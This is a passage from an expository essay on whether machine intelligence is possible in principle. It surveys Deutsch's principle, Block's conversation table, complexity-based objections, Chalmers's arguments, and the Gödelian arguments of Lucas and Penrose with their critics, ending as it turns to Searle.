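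The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle would supply the missing connection. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Such systems include any object on which someone could do an experiment. A machine operates by finite means if it works in steps of some minimum length, moves only a finite part of itself at each step, and follows a rule that someone could write down in full. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the computer from the original, even statistically. With the principle as a premise, the argument runs:

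1. The brain is a finitely realizable physical system.
2. A universal computer can perfectly simulate every such system.
3. So a universal computer could respond to any input exactly as a brain would.

The computer in the second premise is a quantum computer. In classical physics, quantities such as position vary continuously, so a system has more possible states than there are whole numbers. A Turing machine has only as many possible inputs as there are whole numbers, so it can approximate a classical system but not simulate it perfectly. Deutsch therefore replaced classical physics with quantum physics, and the Turing machine with a universal quantum computer, whose memory can hold combinations of 0 and 1. He showed that this computer can perfectly simulate any quantum system with a finite number of distinguishable states.

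This matters less for AI than it may seem, since an intelligent machine doesn't have to be a perfect copy of a brain. A quantum computer also cannot compute any function that a Turing machine can't. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* notes that using one rather than the other can change the running time by at most an exponential factor. That doesn't affect what can be computed in principle, but it could make the simulation useless in practice.

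The second premise could be false. Deutsch regarded it as a claim about nature, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it directly, but it would be refuted if it contradicted a well-tested physical theory. He saw nothing paradoxical in a physical device that computes what no Turing machine can, and Penrose believes the brain depends on physics that would allow this. Deutsch thought the physics known at the time favoured the premise, but that the question had to stay open until physicists understood the universe better.

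If the principle is true, it guarantees that a program exists but does not help anyone write it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, object that nobody could obtain the equations and starting conditions that a brain simulation would need. The conclusion also covers only inputs and outputs, so someone who accepts it can still deny, as Searle does, that the simulation would understand anything.

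### Counting the states of a brain

Part of Deutsch's evidence for his principle was a result that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein published in 1981. If the accepted theory of black holes is right, a system inside a surface of area *A* can have at most

*N* = exp(*Ac*³ / 4*ħG*)

distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed of light, *ħ* the reduced Planck constant and *G* the gravitational constant. This makes possible an argument that needs neither a quantum computer nor any knowledge of how brains work.

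1. A brain fits inside a surface of limited area.
2. Anything inside such a surface has finitely many distinguishable states.
3. In a limited time, a brain can receive only finitely many different sequences of signals.
4. So a finite table could list, for every state and every signal, how likely the brain is to do each thing it might do next, and a finite machine could follow the table.

The philosopher Ned Block gave two reasons for something like the third premise. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) made the empirical claim that if a device over the sense organs rounded off every stimulus finely enough, it would make no difference to the brain or to behaviour. He relied more on the second reason, which concerns the concept of intelligence. Suppose Martians have eyes like film cameras, which send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible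 pictures is finite, and so is the number of possible sequences of them in a given time. If the Martians were otherwise very like us, nobody would call them unintelligent because of their eyes. An intelligent being can therefore have a finite range of inputs, whether or not human beings do.

The argument shows that a finite machine could match a brain's behaviour, but the machine it describes would be extraordinarily large. For a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, big enough to hold a brain, Bekenstein's formula gives a limit of about 10 to the power of 5 × 10^67 possible states. A machine would need more than 10^68 binary digits of memory just to record which of these states the brain was in, and the table would need at least one row for each state. The limit is far too high because it counts every possible arrangement of matter and energy in the sphere, and hardly any of these would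 be a brain. A brain surely needs far fewer states to behave as it does, but the formula does not show how many.

### A table of every conversation

Block's best-known example lists only behaviour and leaves out the brain. Suppose a typed conversation has 1,000 characters and the keyboard has 30 symbols: the alphabet, a space and three punctuation marks. There are then 30^1000, or about 10^1477, possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the list would need the atoms of about 10^1397 universes.

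Most of the list is gibberish. Block imagined a large and clever team, with "a very large grant", picking out the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party talks sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine that uses these strings is very simple. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

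Block also described a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types half of the 1,000 characters, this reduces the number of conversations to about 10^739, which is still far too many to store. He then extended the example from typing to all behaviour. If the range of sensory inputs is finite, a robot could in principle look up what to do in every situation and act as intelligently as a person.

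Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He compared the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The grandmasters deserve the credit for Jones's brilliant play, just as the programmers deserve the credit for any wit in the machine's replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this. Block did not design the machine to show that AI is possible, and whichever side is correct, the table matters here only because it would give the right replies.

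Aaronson uses a lookup table to argue that computability theory cannot show that a computer must fail Turing's test. He assumes, generously, that two people would exchange at most 10^20 bits before one decided that the other was conscious. A table of every exchange within that limit is finite, so there is a computable function that takes the conversation so far and gives the next reply. The argument leaves open whether there is a fundamental obstacle of some other kind.

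The proof is valid, but it would work for any behaviour of limited length. A finite table could also give the correct answer to the halting problem for every program of up to a million characters, though no Turing machine can solve the problem in general. Such a table exists whether or not anyone can fill it in. The proof therefore refutes the claim that no computer could pass a conversational test of fixed length, but it does not show that human thought is especially like computation, since it would apply equally to a being that could solve the halting problem by magic.

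In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose replied to the objection that one could just as well imagine a computer full of false theorems. He wrote that a machine might give all the right answers by luck, but that the odds against it are absurd and the possibility doesn't explain how people decide what is true. Aaronson found this reply unsatisfying because it abandons the original claim, which was about what computers can do, for one about what happens inside them. But Penrose has a point about the table's origin, since Block's programmers already had to be intelligent to fill it in.

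### What complexity adds

Aaronson thinks Penrose had a better reply available. The giant table could pass the test, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Penrose could have conjectured that the same is true of every program able to pass the test. If that were true, no computer that fits in the observable universe could simulate a human brain, even though the brain's behaviour is computable.

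Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for the conjecture and saw little hope of proving it, since mathematicians cannot yet prove even that P and NP are different. The brain gives some reason to doubt it, because it manages conversation with about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections rather than an astronomical table. If the conjecture is true, computers must be vastly less efficient than brains at this one task, and its supporters should be able to explain why. It has also become harder to defend for short conversations. By 2023, as Dennett complained, programs that could pass for people online were widely available and ran on ordinary computers. Fooling people online is easier than passing a strict version of the test, but these programs cannot be using a lookup table, since a table of 1,000-character conversations would be too big for any computer.

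The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a different conjecture to Aaronson: an efficient program may exist, but finding it would take exponential resources. A computer could then simulate a human brain quite easily, but people might never be able to write the program. This conjecture is much harder to dismiss by pointing to the brain, since the brain shows that an efficient solution exists but not that a designer could find one in a reasonable time.

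Aaronson concludes that someone who thinks AI is impossible in principle must either follow Searle and say that a machine could pass every test and still lack a mind, or conjecture that finding or running the program would take an astronomical amount of resources. The table rules out the claim that no program could pass, no matter how many resources were available.

### Finding the program

Russell and Norvig remark that *k* bits of storage can hold only 2^*k* programs. In *Philosophical Foundations*, they define AI as the search for the best of these programs and conclude that it is possible "by definition". This argument is open to Kalai's worry. A single kilobyte (8,192 bits) can already hold about 10^2466 programs to search.

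The best program for a machine may also not be very good. A pocket calculator has a best program, but no program would let it hold a conversation. To show that some machine could be as intelligent as a person, we need a separate reason to think that some value of *k* is large enough. The finite-state argument provides one, but only for values of *k* too large to be practical. Russell and Norvig wrote, half jokingly, that they were tempted to end their discussion at that point. They went on because philosophers want to compare human and machine architectures, and identifying the best program for one doesn't settle how it compares with the other.

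People who expect neural networks to become generally intelligent sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. A network with one hidden layer computes

*g*(*x*) = *C* · *σ*(*Ax* + *b*).

A neural network with one hidden layer multiplies the inputs *x* by a grid of weights *A*, adds the constants *b*, applies a fixed function *σ* to each result, and combines the results using further weights *C*. The universal approximation theorem applies when *σ* is continuous and not a polynomial. For any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some finite network of this kind stays within that margin of *f* everywhere in the region. Roughly, the hidden units contribute small steps or bends, and enough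 of them together can follow any continuous curve.

The universal approximation theorem implies that if intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from inputs to outputs, some neural network can approximate it as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith, who think artificial general intelligence is impossible, accept that the bottleneck is therefore not what networks can represent, but they point out three limits to the theorem. It does not guarantee that training on a finite amount of data will ever find the right weights. It covers only a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas living things face situations that keep changing. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they deny in the case of human intelligence.

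The first limit is serious and undisputed. The theorem also gives no useful upper limit on the number of hidden units, so the network it guarantees might be as impractical as Block's table. The third limit is more doubtful as an objection to possibility. People change their minds during a conversation, but the input can include everything said so far. A reply that depends on the conversation's history is still a function of that history, which is how Block's machine can imitate someone whose mood changes. This does not show whether anyone could learn such a function from examples.

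### Chalmers's arguments and their exceptions

A proof that a program exists does not by itself give us reason to expect that anyone will write it. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gave two arguments for predicting AI "before long", where "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "before long" means within centuries. The first argument is about emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

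1. The brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
3. An emulation of the brain would be AI.
4. So, unless a "defeater" intervenes, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers supports the second premise by saying that a simulation can follow microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes, and that biologists' understanding of living machinery keeps improving with no limit in sight. The first reason is an approximate version of Deutsch's principle and shows at most that an emulation is possible. The claim that people will be able to build one within centuries depends on the second reason, which extrapolates from past progress.

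Chalmers answers several critics by pointing out that the argument assumes little. Penrose and Dreyfus deny that the brain works like a conventional computer, but both can accept that it is a mechanism, and the argument does not require AI to run on a conventional computer. If the brain uses unusual quantum processes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. Searle and Block object that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining intelligence purely in terms of behaviour, because a machine that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

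That leaves people who think something non-physical affects what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this stronger kind. He thinks that even if it were true, engineers might be able to emulate the non-physical part. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

The second argument is shorter.

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
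2. If evolution could do it, people will be able to do it before long.
3. So, unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI before long.

Evolution had no foresight and no intelligence to start from, so Chalmers expects designers who have both to be much faster. An opponent can reply that evolution needed an enormously complicated history that nobody could repeat, or a great deal of luck. Chalmers thinks it plausible that evolution needed no extraordinary luck. But our existence is poor evidence about how much luck it needed, because people can only ask the question on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however unlikely that was. Evolution is strong evidence that a blind process can produce intelligence, but weaker evidence about how long a deliberate search would take.

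Chalmers uses these arguments as the first step in a case for superintelligence. He argues that if programming, machine learning or artificial evolution produced AI, people could keep improving the method, and machines more intelligent than any person would follow. Emulation may be an exception, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. The more intelligent machines could then design even better ones. This step assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers admits that the returns might diminish instead, with a 10 per cent gain leading to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

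All the conclusions hold only if there are no defeaters. Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He avoids defining it as anything that prevents AI, because then the conclusion would be nearly empty. Some defeaters are circumstantial, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might not want to build such machines, or governments might stop them by law or force. Chalmers thinks a motivational defeater is the most likely kind, though he considers it far from obvious that there will be one.

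With these exceptions, Chalmers's conclusion is compatible with nearly everything Dennett predicted. If nobody builds a conscious robot because it would cost too much and people have no use for one, the reasons are a shortage of resources and a lack of motivation, which are both on Chalmers's list. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that the boundary between unfavourable circumstances and inability is blurred, since a severe enough shortage of resources could count as either. If it counts as inability, it is a reason to reject the premise that people will be able to build AI before long.

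### Method, price and date

None of the proofs of possibility provides a usable method. Nobody could actually test every program or list every conversation. Chalmers named four more realistic routes: brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out the others. He wrote that the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and that in 2010 nobody had come close.

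The resources that machine intelligence would require are just as uncertain. The giant table would need more matter than the universe contains, while the brain shows that about a kilogram and a half is enough with the right design. An actual machine could need any amount in between, and resources would go into finding the design as well as building the hardware. If Kalai's conjecture is right, finding the design would take most of them.

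Chalmers lists several predictions by others. The statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000. The novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Such estimates came from trends in computer hardware, progress in brain science and the record of earlier AI research. The arguments from physics and mathematics do not depend on which date is right.

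## Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds exceed any computer

Someone can accept that the brain is a mechanism and still hold that no digital computer could match it. The best-known argument for this view starts from two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Turing replied to a version of it in 1950 that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the limits that apply to machines. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose both tried to show that it is free of them. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if Lucas was right, a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people is impossible even in principle.

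### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of starting formulas, called axioms, and rules for deriving further formulas from them. A computer can check whether a list of formulas is a correct proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a formula and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove every true arithmetical sentence.

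To prove this for a system F, Gödel constructed a sentence about its own provability.

1. Give every formula and every proof in F a number, much as a computer stores text as digits.
2. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so "*y* is the number of a proof of formula number *x*" is a relation between numbers that F can test by calculation. Claims about proofs in F can now be written as claims of arithmetic.
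3. Write a formula with a blank, *x*, that means "putting the number *x* into the blank of formula number *x* gives a sentence with no proof in F". This formula has a number of its own, say *u*.
4. Put *u* into its blank and call the result G. G means that putting *u* into the blank of formula number *u* gives a sentence with no proof in F. But that sentence is G, so G is true if, and only if, F cannot prove G.

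Suppose F proves G. The proof would have a number, and F could prove by calculation that this number encodes a proof of G. F would then prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, adds that showing F cannot prove the negation of G either requires a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. After Gödel, the logician Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

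This reasoning can be formalized in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Penrose uses a version about computer programs, which resembles the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable. Suppose a program A takes a pair of numbers (*q*, *n*) and stops only if program number *q* never stops on input *n*. The program that takes *n* and runs A on (*n*, *n*) also has a number, say *k*. If A stopped on (*k*, *k*), program *k* would stop on input *k*, but A stops on (*k*, *k*) only if program *k* never stops on input *k*. So A never stops on (*k*, *k*), and neither does program *k* on input *k*. Anyone who knows that A is reliable can therefore know that program *k* never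 stops on input *k*, which A cannot establish.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows.

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions, so some formal system represents everything it can produce as true.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true.
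3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

The third step requires a person who asserts the sentence outright to know that the system is consistent, because Gödel's theorem establishes only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. When the machine is a proposed model of that person, they must know that their own reasoning is consistent.

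Lucas compared the dispute to a game. The believer in mechanism goes first and names a definite machine, and Lucas finds a truth that it cannot produce. The believer may add that truth to the machine, but this makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Building in a procedure that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever does not help, because a finite rule has to generate them and the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence too. Turing had objected that such a victory is over only one machine at a time and that people also make mistakes. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, so even a trivial difference would be enough. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, explained that he had used Gödel's theorem, although Turing's is much easier to prove, because Gödel's raises questions of truth.

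Lucas conceded that engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, though he thought no one machine could simulate all of it. He also allowed that a very complicated assembly of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own. He would then no longer count it as a machine "within the meaning of the act", because nobody could work out what it would do from its parts. His conclusion therefore depends partly on how he defines a machine, and an engineer who built such a thing could reasonably claim to have built an artificial mind. This second concession does not cover digital computers, because what they do always follows from their programs and inputs.

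### Can people know that they are consistent?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already objected to this kind of argument in *Minds and Machines* (1960). Given a machine T, a person can prove that if T is consistent, then T's Gödel sentence is true. But T can prove this conditional statement too. To prove something T cannot, the person must also establish that T is consistent, which may be hopeless if T is as complicated as a brain.

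Lucas reports that Putnam also suggested in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system can prove every formula, including its own Gödel sentence, so Gödel's theorem identifies nothing that such a machine could not produce. Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake, as a machine occasionally malfunctions, and withdraw one of the claims when they notice, whereas a really inconsistent system would assert anything. He also imagined a machine that suppresses its contradictions, perhaps by discarding the longer of two conflicting proofs. He thought this would be irrational, because the machine would accept a form of argument in one case and reject it in another merely to avoid an unwelcome result.

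These replies show that people do not tolerate contradictions once they find them, but not that their thinking is free of undiscovered ones. Lucas himself pointed out that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in ordinary ways of thinking, turned out to be inconsistent. He answered that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of a system's consistency within that system. In his view, people can still argue informally for their own consistency, must assume it to think at all, and can resolve to correct any inconsistency that appears.

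A program could do much of this too, including discarding assumptions that led to a contradiction and assuming its own reliability without proof. Lucas replied that any definite rule for adopting new assumptions gives a larger system with its own Gödel sentence. But a person has to know that the larger system is consistent before claiming to know that its Gödel sentence is true, so Putnam's objection applies again.

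In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew the weaker conclusion from the argument that if a person is a Turing machine, that person cannot find out which one. This would be a limit on self-knowledge that a machine could also have.

Gödel had been more cautious than Lucas. In his 1951 lecture at Brown University, *Some basic theorems on the foundations of mathematics and their philosophical implications*, he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some Diophantine problems are absolutely unsolvable. A Diophantine problem is about whether an equation has whole-number solutions, and it is absolutely unsolvable if no proof that a human mind could conceive would settle it. Lucas's conclusion amounts to the first alternative, but Gödel's theorem does not exclude the second. The logician George Boolos, whom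 Feferman quotes, added that it is not obvious what it would mean to say that a mind is a Turing machine.

### Penrose's two versions

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and extended it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In a reply to nine critics of the second book, he calls the simpler version the "bare" argument (Penrose 1996).

1. Suppose that mathematicians decide what is true by following an algorithm that they can know to be sound.
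2. If they know that it is sound, they know that it is consistent, so they can see that its Gödel sentence is true.
3. The algorithm cannot establish that sentence.
4. So mathematicians are not following an algorithm that they can know to be sound.

This version is more careful than Lucas's because the assumption that we can know our own reasoning to be consistent is now stated in the first line. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts the conclusion but finds it no threat to AI, because our reasoning might follow a sound algorithm that is too complicated for us to recognise as sound.

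Penrose thinks this very unlikely. In *Shadows of the Mind* he argued that the algorithm would consist of axioms and rules of inference, and that mathematicians would hardly rely on rules they found doubtful. Chalmers objects that a simulation of a whole brain would not look like a tidy system of logic. A mathematician could convert it into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the original program, and no one could tell by inspection whether they were valid. We might discover which algorithm we follow by studying brains, but this would not help Penrose, because the information would come from outside the algorithm, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a system from learning about its own consistency in that way.

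Penrose answers that even if nobody could understand the finished algorithm, people could understand the process that produced it. He argues that engineers who made a mathematical robot with neural networks and simulated evolution could use their knowledge of those methods to construct the corresponding formal system. But they could know how the system was produced without knowing that it is sound. The engineers who train a language model, for example, know the training procedure and cannot infer from it that every arithmetic statement the model produces will be true.

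The 1994 book also contains a new argument, which Penrose regarded as its central one and which most of his critics missed. In outline, it runs:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof that people could in principle use. For short, "I am F".
2. I trust my own methods of proof, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". On the same supposition F′ is sound too, because adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound.
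4. So, supposing that I am F, I can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. F′ has all my methods and the same supposition, so it should be able to prove whatever I can infer from them. But it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
6. So I am not F, whichever system F is.

The second step uses our knowledge of our own consistency. Chalmers considers this argument much better than its predecessors because nobody has to examine F and certify it. He thinks the mistake is to assume that we know, beyond all doubt, that we are sound. Together with a little arithmetic and some ordinary assumptions about what we know of our own beliefs, that assumption leads to a contradiction even if we are not computers.

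A sentence H can be constructed, in the same way as Gödel's, to mean "I do not believe H". If I believed H, my belief would be false. So if my beliefs are sound, I do not believe H, and H is true. Now suppose I know that my beliefs are sound. Then I can conclude that H is true, so I believe H, which makes H false. This contradiction arises without assuming that I follow an algorithm. Chalmers, who credits the idea to Daryl McCullough and to an earlier theorem by Löb, concludes that Penrose has blamed the wrong assumption.

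Penrose replies that the contradiction disappears if we restrict the kind of claim involved. His argument needs only statements that a particular program never stops, and H is not one of these. He imagines a being that always judges such statements correctly and privately believes that it does so. This being is not contradictory, although it could not be a computer.

The example shows that limited trust in oneself can be coherent, but not that human mathematicians have infallible knowledge of their own soundness, even on this limited range of questions. The consistency of F can itself be written as a statement that a program searching for a contradiction in F never stops. Someone who thinks that we are computers will therefore say that we can be confident of our methods but cannot have the certainty that Penrose's second step requires.

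Solomon Feferman, a logician at Stanford, thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, so he had no stake in defending AI, but he found several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. For example, Penrose claimed that a consistent system always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added. A counterexample is ordinary arithmetic with the added false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent by Gödel's second theorem. Its Gödel sentence is equivalent to the system's consistency, which implies that arithmetic is consistent, so adding that sentence contradicts the false axiom. Feferman did not think the errors by themselves undermined Penrose's case, and Penrose accepted the corrections.

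Feferman's more general criticism was that the Gödelian argument added nothing to the case against mechanism. He thought it was enough to observe that mathematicians reach proofs through insight and rules of thumb, not by listing proofs until the right one turns up. He also rejected the suggestion in Penrose's account that we can recognise a system's consistency only by grasping the mathematical objects it describes. Logicians can sometimes show that one system is consistent if another, more trustworthy system is. Such a proof gives us better reason to believe the first system is consistent, but only if we trust the second.

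### Fallible methods that work well

The objections so far concern whether we know that we are sound. Dennett (1989), in *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind*, questioned whether a lack of guaranteed methods tells us anything about how mathematicians think. A chess program may be superb at achieving checkmate, although no practical algorithm guarantees it. The program still owes its skill to an algorithm for playing chess, whose rules of thumb work well without being certain to win. In the same way, brains may run algorithms that are good at recognising mathematical truths, even if no algorithm recognises them all. Those algorithms may have evolved to keep their owners alive rather than to do mathematics.

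Chess is a finite game, so a perfect method exists but is too slow to use, whereas no algorithm can decide every arithmetical question. Dennett's point still holds, because a fallible method can be very successful at both.

Penrose accepts that individual mathematicians often make errors, but says his argument concerns what people can establish in principle. Mathematicians, he says, can correct their errors by checking their work against an ideal standard of proof, and he asks how beings that only compute could keep getting closer to a standard that no computation captures. He also doubts that natural selection could have produced an algorithm for advanced mathematics, since our remote ancestors had no use for such mathematics. He thinks selection is more likely to have favoured a general capacity for understanding.

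Dennett can agree that evolution favoured a general capacity. He and Penrose disagree about whether that capacity is computational, and the evolutionary argument does not settle this. A procedure can also approach a standard without always meeting it. A program that finds proofs and removes the mistakes it discovers will get closer to the truth, even though it will never reach some truths.

Penrose also responds to the problem of errors by arguing that any limited body of mathematical claims contains only finitely many mistakes, so it would take a kind of conspiracy to prevent a computation from weeding them all out. Some program would certainly output only the correct claims. But as with Block's table of conversations, its existence does not mean that anyone could identify it or know that it had removed every error.

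### Uncomputable physics in the brain

If Penrose's argument succeeds, something in the brain does what no computer can do. In *Emperor's new mind*, a summary of the 1989 book, Penrose (1990) therefore asks whether minds are subject to the laws of physics and what those laws are. Existing quantum theory does not explain such an ability, because Deutsch's quantum computer computes only functions that a Turing machine can also compute, so Penrose predicts a new theory.

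In quantum theory, a particle can be in a combination of several states, but a measurement finds it in only one of them. Physicists call this change a collapse and disagree about what it is. Penrose suggests that gravity causes it through a process that no algorithm can reproduce. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the brain uses these collapses and that they occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells and other cells.

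Penrose acknowledged in 1996 that this theory had yet to be discovered. He expected its observable effects to be nearly the same as those of existing physics, just as Einstein's theory of gravity nearly matches Newton's in most situations. No experiment could show directly that nature is uncomputable, because every experiment produces a finite amount of data. Physicists would have to confirm the theory in other ways and then prove mathematically that it is uncomputable. They infer that classical physics is deterministic in a similar way, from the equations of well-tested theories.

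The evidence on the proposal is mixed, and none of it bears on uncomputability. In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), Max Tegmark calculated that the brain's warm surroundings would destroy the relevant quantum states within about 10^-13 seconds, whereas nerve cells take around 10^-3 seconds to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated times of up to about 10^-4 seconds. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), Donadi and colleagues looked for the faint radiation that the simplest version of gravity-related collapse should produce. They did not find it, which counts against that version but not against versions that predict no radiation.

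*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan et al., 2024) found that rats given a microtubule-binding drug stayed conscious about a minute longer under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but a drug can act on them through ordinary chemistry. Penrose has kept to his view, and New Scientist headlined a 2022 interview with his claim that consciousness must be beyond computable physics. Chalmers doubts that the proposal would explain consciousness even if it were true, because it is no clearer why quantum processes should give rise to experience than why computation should.

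### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use Gödel's method to prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, under their strict definitions of these terms. They do not claim that human minds exceed every machine.

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
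- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
- A system is human-level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

In the simplest case, a deterministic system A must decide whether programs eventually stop, and it always gives an answer. As in the halting problem proof, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that queries A about itself, runs for ever if the answer is "stops", and otherwise stops at once. If A is accurate, it cannot answer "stops", because the program would then run for ever. The program therefore stops. People who trust A can follow this proof, but A can't give the right answer. Retraining A to handle this program creates a new system, and the same method produces another program that the new system can't answer correctly.

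The result extends to systems that answer partly at random and to other tasks. In some planning problems, people who trust the system can prove that no sequence of moves reaches the goal, while the system can only answer "don't know". In another version, the system is asked whether a path connects two points in a network of size *T*. It needs almost *T* steps to answer, although a proof of fixed length shows that there is no path. The result also covers systems that give probabilities. If such a system always finishes and its stated probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true ones, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

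The definition of trust avoids Lucas's difficulty by assuming consistency instead of requiring people to know it. The people who solve the problem have a proof only if A really is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is also prone to error and say they are not arguing that it is superior. The proof does not require the trusting party to be human, so a second AI system that assumed A to be accurate could solve the problem that A cannot solve. If a person's judgements followed a program, the same construction would produce a problem that the person could not solve.

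The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, since one failure on a specially constructed problem disqualifies a system. By the same standard, a mathematician who could never solve one problem that someone else can would not be a human-level reasoner. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect accurate and trusted machines to be bad at ordinary mathematics.

### What machine mathematics can refute

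AI systems have become much better at proving theorems since Penrose wrote his books. Google DeepMind (2024) reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* that two of its systems together solved four of the six problems in that year's Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. In 2025 a version of the company's Gemini model solved five of the six problems, writing its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and the contest's graders gave it a gold-medal score.

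One of the 2024 systems, AlphaProof, writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. When a Lean proof passes, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it, though someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. If a proof is written in ordinary prose, mathematicians have to check the steps themselves.

These achievements do not refute Lucas. A Lean proof is a derivation in a formal system, which Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from producing, and Lucas expected machines to outdo people in nearly every respect. Even a machine that solved every problem mathematicians had ever set would have a Gödel sentence it could not prove, if it was consistent. A finite list of successes cannot show that either machines or people are free of such a limit.

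The achievements do count against some predictions about machines. Feferman thought machines could not share the understanding by which mathematicians find proofs. Machines can now find difficult proofs, though they may still lack that understanding. Penrose maintained that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer without genuine understanding, and that no computational approach to AI could produce a robot with human mathematical ability. Gold-medal results at the Olympiad make both claims harder to defend, although a contest with set questions and known answers covers only a small part of a mathematician's work.

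Penrose could reply that the understanding came from the people whose mathematics the machines learned from. He made a similar point about stored answers, which a programmer has to understand to choose correctly. That reply would be less convincing for a theorem that nobody had proved before, so new results with machine-checked proofs test the reply better than any contest. Existing AI systems run on ordinary digital computers, which do not use uncomputable physics. If they can prove new theorems, a mathematician's ability to do so is no evidence that brains rely on such physics.

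## The claim that programs cannot produce understanding or consciousness

Lucas and Penrose looked for something that people can do and computers cannot. John Searle (1932–2025) granted for the sake of argument that a computer could answer questions as well as any person, but he denied that running a program could make it understand the questions.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a machine running a program that answers questions about a story literally understands the story. He took his example from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which had written such programs. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but a reader can tell that he didn't. Schank's programs could give answers of this kind because they contained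 general information about restaurants.

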